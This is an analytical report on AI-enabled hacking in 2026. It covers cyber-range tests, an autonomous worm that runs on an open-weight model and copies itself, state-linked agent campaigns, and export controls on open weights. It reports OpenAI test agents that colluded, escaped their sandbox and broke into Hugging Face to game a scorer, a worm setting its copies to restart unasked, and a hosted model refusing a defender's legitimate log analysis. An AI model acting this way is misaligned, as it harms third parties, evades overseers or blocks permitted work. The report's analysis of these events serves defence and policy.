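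### Networks with nobody watching

Irregular also tried GLM-5.3 on its multi-stage scenarios. The model completed 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The sets of scenarios differ, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is much wider than the one on ExploitBench. An open model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits but was still far behind leading closed models at completing a multi-stage attack, so no single number of months describes how far open models lag.

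Most of these simulated networks have no defenders. The Last Ones also has no defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The results therefore probably overstate how well the models would do against a defended network. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a March 2026 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If every failed attempt risks alerting someone, an attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten can't simply keep trying against the same company.

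Closed models have meanwhile completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first, in April, and GPT-5.5 followed soon afterwards, succeeding in two of ten attempts, as Digital Today reported. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to complete it.

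AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both of these closed OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models started with network access but no passwords, and had to obtain a stored form of an administrator's password from the research department's systems. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

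In these runs the models worked out routes that the designers had not prepared, which is closer to a real attack than anything in The Last Ones. On one route, a router that the designers had misconfigured let the models pretend to be inside the network and skip the outer machines that AISI had meant them to break into first. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, so exploiting one is a realistic skill, but this one made the test easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security lists further limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection for stored passwords, the machines lacked recent patches, and no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion.

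The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI's report on Zero Energy covers only OpenAI's closed models, so it doesn't measure how far open models lag behind on a network like this. If the lag of four to seven months also held here, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

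## An experiment with a worm that composes its own attacks

AISI's ranges test how far a model gets through one network from one starting point. A worm also has to copy itself to the machines it takes over, so that each copy can attack others. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a worm that runs on an open-weight model and spreads without human direction. They tested it on an isolated network. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of the claim that a model adapts to its target.

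### Encoded and generated logic

A traditional worm runs on what Guan and colleagues call *encoded logic*, a set of exploits that its author prepared in advance. WannaCry carried one exploit. A worm could carry hundreds and try them all on every machine, but it would still be limited to that set. With *generated logic*, a model examines each machine, proposes a way in, tries it and uses the result to decide what to try next.

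Suppose both kinds of worm reach an office that has patched Inkwell. The traditional one tries its fifty-line script, fails and moves on. The one with a model might find that the office's print server still has its default password, and use it to log in.

During the experiment, the worm could not download software it needed on one machine because the researchers had forgotten to install a security certificate there. Its instructions did not cover this problem, but it identified the cause and found another way to get the software. A script would have stopped unless its author had written it to handle a missing certificate.

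But much of this worm was also written in advance. The researchers built software around the model that divides an attack into stages, keeps notes, supplies reference material about known flaws and does most of the copying. In earlier tests, models of this size had been too weak for such attacks, and Guan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to this software.

### Fifteen runs on 33 machines

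The model dates from 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues used it without further training. Their network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small devices such as a printer and a camera. They planted at least one exploitable weakness on each machine. On 15 machines, the planted routes to full control used published flaws, including the one that EternalBlue attacks. The other 18 had only weaknesses such as default or reused passwords, wrong permissions and badly written web applications.

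Each of the 15 runs began with one copy of the worm and lasted seven days. The worm could change its own code, so the researchers read its logs and also inspected the machines directly.

| What the worm did | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained an administrator's control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

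Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the 23.1 machines it exploited divided by the 31.3 whose weakness it had identified. The Hacker News (2026) more accurately described the figure as a share of the machines that the worm actively targeted.

Only 44% of individual exploitation attempts succeeded, and two-thirds of the failures came from mistakes in the attack code or commands that the model wrote. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy of itself. It compromised one machine in all 15 attempts and another in only 1 of 54. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts against the EternalBlue flaw, where a well-tested exploit written in advance would probably have done better.

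Guan and colleagues did not run a traditional worm with a large stock of exploits on the same network, so we can't tell how many of the 23.1 machines their worm compromised because it adapted. The best evidence of adaptation is that once the worm had identified a weakness with no ready-made exploit, it exploited that weakness about 55% of the time, compared with 52% for published flaws. It also did about as well without Metasploit as with it.

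### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The model could not have memorized these flaws in training, so these results are not open to the doubt Irregular raised about GLM-5.3's.

But the worm did not discover these flaws either. The researchers gave it public information about each one. For two of the three, that information included instructions for exploiting the flaw, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. In those cases it was adapting a known attack, which is easier than working one out from a notice. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a worm could use new flaws within hours after they are disclosed. The experiment didn't test this, because the network was cut off from the internet and the researchers had prepared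 the information beforehand.

Like the ExploitBench scores, these results suggest that a model can outlast a patch, not that it can find new flaws.

### What one patch would stop

Guan and colleagues argue that patching the fixed set of flaws a traditional worm exploits has been enough to interrupt its spread. NotPetya was a partial exception because it could also spread using stolen passwords. A worm that generates its own attack logic would have many more ways to spread that don't depend on a fixed set of flaws.

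Suppose each infected machine infects three others before somebody cleans it. The worm dies out if defenders reduce that number below one. If it carries only the Inkwell exploit, patching a little over two-thirds of the machines is enough. If the Inkwell flaw accounts for only a fifth of its infections, patching Inkwell everywhere reduces the number from 3 to 2.4, and the worm keeps spreading. Defenders can still stop it by closing any combination of routes that accounts for a little over two-thirds of its infections.

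In the test network, patching every published flaw would have closed the planted route to full control on 15 machines and left it open on 18. Each of those 18 would have needed a changed password, a corrected permission or a repaired application. The owner of a real network could apply these known remedies one by one. The experiment can't show how many such repairs would stop a worm in practice, because every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other.

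The other consequence is that no provider can cut the worm off, because it runs an open-weight model on stolen machines. Guan and colleagues call providers' controls "structurally irrelevant" to it. This follows from the worm's design, though the worm still needs somewhere to run the model.

### Where the model ran

Guan and colleagues describe a worm that runs its model on the GPUs of machines it has captured. In the 15 main runs, however, the researchers provided the model from a shared pool because they had only 30 GPUs for all the runs. Copies of the worm sent their requests back through earlier copies to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. Disconnecting that machine would probably have cut the other copies off from the model, so these runs did not test the claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

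The researchers tested the missing step separately. They gave the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs, and in 22 of 32 attempts it installed the model there and started a copy of itself that used the model. Each part of the design therefore worked at least some of the time, but no run showed the worm operating entirely on computers it had broken into.

Many offices don't own a GPU of this class, for which the paper cites prices of $25,000 to $40,000. A worm could still spread through such an office by sending its requests to GPUs captured elsewhere. It would then need a connection out of the network for every decision, and the office's administrators could block that connection.

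In another experiment, reported in May 2026, the American organisation Palisade Research found that models could break into a machine through a flawed web application and install a working model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that also ran on one GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one trial it spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, according to tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*. Palisade had also deliberately made its targets vulnerable, and it tested only four kinds of flaw. But its models copied their own weights from one machine to the next, a step that the main runs of the worm experiment did not include.

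Anthropic looked at much cheaper devices in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that its researchers spread a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of responses from its model for each target. At the boxes' speed, 200 responses of 500 tokens each would take about three days.

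Anthropic also tested whether a model could manage the copying across eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. However, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, and the devices let it in without a password. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the result an upper bound on real-world success. No smaller open model completed the sequence by itself. Guan and colleagues' small model may have done better because it had software designed for the job. Anthropic expects small models to become capable enough by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

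### A network that nobody was defending

The test network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or people watching for intruders. The researchers also gave the worm logins for at least two of the machines. All this made the worm's task easier than it would be in a well-run company.

On the other hand, Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide the worm or make it harder to remove, and a criminal would probably include some. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks involving AI agents, judges the experiment to be stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation.

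The counts for each machine add up to about 44 failed attempts per run, any of which could raise an alarm on a defended network. If each had a 5% chance of prompting a response, independently of the others, defenders would respond at least once in about 90% of runs. They would often have time to act, because the worm took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues say it spreads more slowly than worms that replay fixed exploits, though they expect faster hardware and more efficient models to narrow the gap.

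HotHardware's *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* argues that existing methods of detecting attacks on published flaws should still catch such a worm. That is plausible when the worm exploits those flaws, but less so when it logs in with reused passwords, because such a login can look like ordinary work.

### Isolation, detection and searching first

Guan and colleagues discuss several defences but tested none of them. One is to divide a network into small sections and check every request for access, even from inside. In the earlier example, if each copy could reach only a quarter as many vulnerable machines, it would infect 0.75 others instead of 3, and the worm would die out even if no machine were patched.

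Defenders can also watch for an agent's behaviour instead of the signature of a particular exploit. The worm behaved in regular ways, such as using the same passwords on machine after machine. Guan and colleagues warn that these patterns are specific to their prototype, and that an attacker could tell a model to avoid them.

Defenders who detect a worm like this also have to remove it thoroughly. In one run, which the researchers excluded from their results, they had accidentally included the network's administrator passwords with the worm. It found them and spread quickly. The researchers shut down what they thought was every copy, but one they had missed reinfected the network. In two other runs, the worm set its copies to restart if stopped, although nobody had asked it to. Cleanup would therefore mean changing passwords as well as stopping programs. La Nouvelle Tribune cites an earlier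 case in which internet providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, malicious software that takes over household devices. This cleared 92% of the infections in 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice.

The defence closest to the argument for openness is to run the same system on one's own network and fix what it finds. The worm identified the weakness on 95% of the machines but took over only 70%. An owner needs only to find the weakness, so the model was more useful for finding what to repair than for carrying out attacks. The owner would still have to sort out false reports and make the repairs. The advantage also depends on the model being poor at writing attack code, and Guan and colleagues expect it to improve.

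Guan and colleagues have not published the worm's code, and they left some of their methods out of the paper. They plan to release the test network and are working with the University of Toronto on a way for vetted researchers to request the rest. Their paper was still under peer review when they posted it, and nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiment. According to HotHardware, determined attackers could rebuild the worm anyway. They would have to write the surrounding software themselves, but anyone has been able to download the model since 2025.

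## What real attacks show about speed and human direction

Guan and colleagues suggest that a worm like theirs could use new flaws within hours of disclosure. Attackers already come close to that speed. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracked attacks on flaws with published exploit code, and 88% of the exploitation it saw between January and June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. A fast attack is therefore weak evidence that AI was involved. To judge what models have changed, we need to know how fast attackers were before, and whether defenders have become faster or slower.

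### How long attackers and owners take

Google's threat intelligence group measures the time to exploit, the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The latest figure comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The earlier figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

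The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on breaches, which includes how long organisations take to patch flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The latest edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* adds the time between a flaw's disclosure and CISA's listing of it as exploited.

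| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Patch release to first known exploitation, mean (Google) | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited, median (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| The same, mean (Rapid7) | 61 days | 28.5 days |
| Time to patch a catalogued flaw fully, median (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |

The 7 days and the 43 days cannot be added to show that attackers have a 50-day lead, because one figure is a mean across flaws, the other is a median for repairs, and they cover different sets of flaws.

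A few long-lived zero-days could bring the mean down to −7 days even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten Inkwell flaws, nine of them 20 days after the patch and one 250 days before it. The mean is −7 days, yet an office that installs every patch within two weeks is safe from nine of the ten attacks. Kutscher infers from the negative mean that exploitation before a patch is routine, which may be true, but the mean alone doesn't establish it. Rapid7's mean is skewed the other way. Half of its flaws reached CISA's catalogue within five days, and a minority that took much longer raised the mean to 28.5 days.

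Verizon's median patching time of 43 days probably understates the delay. SecurityWeek reports that organisations patched only 26% of the catalogued flaws during the year, down from 38%. If about three-quarters remained unpatched, 43 days can't be the median for all of them, so it presumably covers only completed repairs. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports the 43 days as a mean rather than a median.

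All these measures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. Rapid7 puts the exploited share of disclosures at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. It counted 146 serious, newly disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. An office that learns of a new flaw usually won't face an attack on it within a week, but it can't be sure which flaws are the exceptions.

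### AI's share of the change

Most of the fall in Google's measure happened too early for AI to explain it. The mean fell by 64 days between 2018 and 2024, and by only six in 2025. Happe and colleagues date the marked jump in models' hacking ability to around November 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Its investigators found malicious programs that queried language models while running, but they traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

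Verizon's researchers reached a similar view. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a flaw. This was the most common way in, replacing stolen passwords, which had ranked first throughout the report's history. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) says the researchers attribute the change more to organisations falling behind on patches than to attackers using AI, though they expect new models to make matters worse.

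The patching figures fit this explanation. SecurityWeek reports that the typical organisation had 50% more catalogued flaws to patch than a year earlier. Suppose it previously had 100 and patched 38. With 150 flaws and a patch rate of 26%, it would patch 39, about as many as before, but leave 111 open instead of 62. This calculation is rough because Verizon's two figures may not describe the same organisations, but it suggests that organisations had more flaws to patch and no more capacity to patch them.

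Criminals have also become much faster by organising better, which takes planning and ordinary software but no language model. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and hand over access to others, such as ransomware gangs. Kutscher reports that the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in.

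AI's share may well be larger in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* quotes CrowdStrike's researchers as saying that leading models are "likely contributing" to the rising number of disclosed flaws. More disclosed flaws would mean more patches to apply, even if no attacker used a model. None of these organisations has given a percentage for AI's contribution.

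### Operators with a hosted model

Reports of particular attacks show more directly what models do for attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on other organisations.

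*AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* (Piscitello) reports 30 targets, including technology firms, financial companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Human operators gave instances of Claude Code tasks ranging from surveying the targets to copying out data. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented case in which AI agents gained access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection. The model carried out up to 90% of the intrusion activity, according to *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025).

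That percentage describes how much of the work the model did, and an attack can depend entirely on the remaining 10%. In an intrusion of 100 steps, a person might perform only ten, but those could include choosing the victim and deciding what to steal. The time saved matters more for the number of attacks, because an operator who used to spend 100 hours on each victim and now spends ten can attack ten victims in the same time.

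Claude is a closed model that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Keeping the weights private did not stop a capable group from using it, but it let Anthropic notice and disrupt the campaign. No provider can do the same when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. But one success doesn't show how many other campaigns a provider fails to notice.

### One controller and more than 200 targets

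A larger campaign began on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike attributed it to Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group linked to China. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that within 11 days a single controlling system had directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence and semiconductors.

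The group used ARTEX, an AI-powered penetration-testing framework developed in China, and ran it mainly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A human operator directed the work. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts containing written instructions, labelled as coming from a human, on what the agents should look for and take. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500.

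The number of commands an agent issues is a poor measure of what it achieves, because hundreds of them may fail. But National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the agents pursued several routes into a network at once and changed approach when one failed. This is evidence of adaptation on real networks, some of them presumably defended. Guan and colleagues could test for it only on an undefended network.

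The number of successful attacks depends on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of its targets, or 70%, but this number includes organisations where the company had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. It confirmed that the attackers had done something after getting in, such as installing a backdoor, at nine organisations, fewer than 5% of the targets. Any estimate of the damage lies between these figures. CrowdStrike sells the kind of protection it recommends against such attacks.

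The campaign was probably cheap for its size. In one intrusion, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens. This would cost roughly $17 at the rate AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 per 100 million tokens. The group may have used a different DeepSeek model or paid a different price, but even ten times as much would be little for a state-linked group to spend on attacking a foreign ministry.

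This looks like the best real example so far of attackers misusing an open model, but how much openness contributed is uncertain. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access to hosted versions. If Vapor Panda used the hosted service, DeepSeek could in principle have cut it off, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but no company could have done so if the group ran the weights itself. Neither The Vanguard USA nor National Law Review makes clear which it did. Amar Ujala's *AI बना साइबर जासूसी का हथियार* reports that the attackers also used a commercial model.

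The same article describes ARTEX as open source, so the campaign also continues the older history of released attack tools. Penetration testers can use ARTEX, just as they use Metasploit. By late October, CrowdStrike and Microsoft had between them linked it to two separate Chinese groups, and CrowdStrike thought it was quickly becoming popular with others. Unlike Metasploit, ARTEX also supplies some of the skill that an operator once had to bring, provided it is connected to a capable model. Vapor Panda already had that skill, having attacked governments since 2021, but it seems to have gained the ability to run many attacks at once.

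### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face without any person telling them to. OpenAI was testing two closed models on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing tasks that Z.AI also used. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the hacking. OpenAI ran the tests in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and it had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

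About 22% of the tasks in OpenAI's tests had never been solved by any model, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could exchange messages through a service that supplied them all with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They investigated for METR, which evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research.

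The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the same service. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks, and about 700 of them joined an attack on it. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into its production network. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of that network to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

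*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. The agents were trying to pass a test, though accounts differ on how. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

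The incident supports several of the critics' claims. The agents found new flaws, combined them with exposed passwords, and kept going when an attempt failed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the individual techniques were familiar and that only the speed and autonomy were new. That is compatible with the critics' case, which does not require models to invent new kinds of attack.

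The Hugging Face attack also differs in kind from the misuse of a released exploit. A published exploit does nothing until somebody decides to run it against someone. Anyone could download EternalBlue, but a person had to build it into WannaCry and release the worm. Schneier asks how the Hugging Face attack differs from the Morris worm, an experiment that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. One answer is that the Morris worm used methods its author had written into it and spread to whatever it could reach. OpenAI's agents were given an unrelated task, worked out that a particular company might have something useful for it, and found the flaws they needed along the way. Nobody could have warned Hugging Face before the test began, because nobody knew it would be a target.

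People had still made choices that led to this. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and it gave some agents far more computing power than its customers can buy. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already misusing the shared service, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The tests that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, a scale few attackers could afford. OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out such restraints.

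Both models were closed, so the attack provides little evidence about open release. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, but it did help afterwards. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the workloads that used this family of research models and locked away the weights, which it could not have done with copies on strangers' computers. The case matters for openness only if open models reach a similar level, because people could then run groups of agents like this on purpose. OpenAI expects attackers to do so before long, and advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need "continuous human direction".

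### The victim turns to an open model

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted a model to reconstruct what the intruders had done and which passwords they had touched. They first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting the attackers' real commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the refusal came from a model made by a leading American AI company, which Hugging Face did not name.

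The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave its network. Safeguards on commercial products had blocked the staff's cleanup work, even though the agents that broke in had been running with their own safeguards off.

Kapoor and colleagues predicted this difficulty in 2024, when they doubted that a company could tell whether a request came from a defender or an attacker. Willison (2026) calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an emergency.

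The case shows that refusals can obstruct a genuine defender responding to an intrusion, and that open weights can get around the problem. It is harder to say how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, partly with AI, and doesn't report that the refusals let the intruders do more damage. A provider could also solve the problem without releasing weights, by approving known security teams in advance for a less restricted version of its model, though this would help only teams that apply and qualify before they need it.

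Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because it has the hardware and expertise to run a large model and its business depends on open models. Readers of its disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation with a smaller model could have done the same, but one success isn't enough evidence to tell.

The episode also does not show that defenders need the most capable models to be open. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the log, even though it was well behind the leading closed models at attacking networks.

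### What attackers were short of

Striking incidents don't establish that breaches have become more common. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* (June 2026), Saxe argued that AI had produced no surge in successful attacks and that nobody should be surprised. Over his long career in the security industry, he found that testers hired to break into a company's systems nearly always succeeded. If attackers can generally get into a network when they choose to, a shortage of zero-days isn't holding them back, and a model that finds more of them helps attackers little.

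Saxe also argued that if flaws had been the bottleneck for attackers, models would by then have caused a sharp rise in breaches. Many intrusions go unobserved, but attackers who stay in a network and do anything useful there will occasionally be seen, so a large increase would have left some trace. He concluded that defenders stood to gain more than attackers from wide access to the best models. He said people had been wrong to raise the same fears about earlier technologies such as Metasploit and fuzzing.

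The yearly figures support his premise. Attackers exploit fewer than 1% of disclosed flaws, and organisations leave most of the exploited ones unpatched, so attackers already have plenty to use. They also have other ways in. Mandiant found that 11% of intrusions began with a deceptive phone call and another 10% with access left over from an earlier compromise. If breaches that begin with an exploited flaw doubled and all others stayed the same, Verizon's total would rise by 31%.

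Some attackers do want zero-days. Kutscher describes espionage groups that use them against routers and similar equipment, where security software usually can't run. RAND estimated that keeping secret exploits working is expensive, which also suggests that groups that can't afford it would greatly value a cheap supply.

A bigger difficulty is that models supply labor as well as zero-days. Suppose a gang has enough people to attempt ten intrusions a month and succeeds in eight. An unlimited supply of zero-days could raise that to ten at most. But if agents do 90% of the work, as they reportedly did for GTG-1002, the same people can attempt 100 intrusions a month and, at the old success rate, succeed in 80. Breaches would then rise tenfold even if Saxe is right that flaws were never scarce.

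Vapor Panda's campaign suggests that skilled labour had limited attacks, since one controlling system reached more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Other limits may remain. A spy agency still needs people who can make sense of what it steals, and a ransomware gang still needs victims who will pay. Breaches could therefore rise by much less than the number of attempts.

In August, after Saxe wrote, Meyers said in CrowdStrike's announcement of its yearly threat-hunting report that AI "is now embedded in modern adversary operations". CrowdStrike then observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in roughly the first four weeks of October. This increase is the closest thing yet to the surge that Saxe looked for and did not find.

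But CrowdStrike counted attacks that use agents, whereas Saxe's claim was about how often attackers succeed. If a group breaks into ten ministries by hand in September and ten with agents in October, CrowdStrike's count rises by ten, but the monthly number of breaches stays the same. The company may also have become better at recognising agents, particularly once it knew what traces ARTEX leaves. Testing Saxe's claim would require comparable totals of all breaches before and after the new models arrived. The 2026 Mandiant and Verizon reports can't provide them, because their data end in December and October 2025 respectively.

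Even complete reports for 2026 would miss many intrusions that had not yet been discovered. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its discovery, but 122 days for espionage cases. If that pattern held, half of the espionage intrusions that began in early June would still have been hidden at the start of October. The medians also exclude intrusions that were never found. Some attackers stay hidden for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep network logs for only 90. Saxe's argument that a surge would be visible is therefore stronger for ransomware, whose victims soon know something is wrong, than for espionage.

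It is also hard to tell from outside what kind of model an attacker used. Hugging Face guessed that its intruders used either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, and the company learned the truth only because OpenAI came forward. A count of breaches caused by open models would contain many such guesses.

Finally, Saxe looked for a surge at a time when attackers could not freely use the most capable models. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Z.AI did not announce GLM-5.3 until August. Breaches would have stayed level whether attackers had little to gain from such models or withholding them was working, so his observation doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights.

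## How the open releases of 2026 were handled

Since about the end of August 2026, anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3, which wrote complete browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Before security researchers publish an exploit, they customarily warn the maker of the affected software privately and wait for a patch. Governments and developers tried several ways of limiting or delaying access to capable models during 2026, and Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed this practice most closely.

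### The June access order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are closed models that customers use through Anthropic's servers. Mythos 5 is the version without cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order suspended access for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the order required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American defenders, to whom the order did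 not apply. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic said the government had given it no written details. It understood that someone had shown officials how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic objected that the technique had turned up only minor flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without any workaround. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the marginal risk was small, and the order also stopped defenders from doing ordinary repair work. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

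Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, dates the release to 13 June, the day after the order. CAISI (2026) gives 16 June, which is probably more reliable because CAISI is the government body that assessed the model. Either date is too soon after the order for Z.AI to have trained the model in response.

Sivesind presented the release of GLM-5.2 as exactly what export controls were meant to prevent, since a Chinese company was giving away a model that found flaws about as well as a restricted American one. It did so on some targeted tests, but on broader ones AISI put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models, and it was much worse than they were at writing exploits. An attacker searching code for common flaws would lose little by switching to GLM-5.2, but one who needed difficult exploits would lose much more. The release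 shows that an order to an American company can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model, though restricting the stronger models may still have achieved something.

Saxe had argued in June that a lack of zero-days was not what held attackers back, but he took the open model more seriously. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he listed the private discovery of zero-days among the abilities that would make attackers' work easier. He still thought the debate focused too much on denying attackers the best models.

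The shutdown may also have helped the open model GLM-5.2 spread. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that the shutdown raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and created an opening for Chinese rivals. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.AI had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.AI did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is true, Z.AI reproduced some of those models' abilities even though their weights were private.

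### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after assessing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that selected launch partners would use the model first, and that Z.AI would offer its most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. The company would also audit selected open-source projects under the name Open Source Shield. On the same day it opened a website listing the flaws its programme had found.

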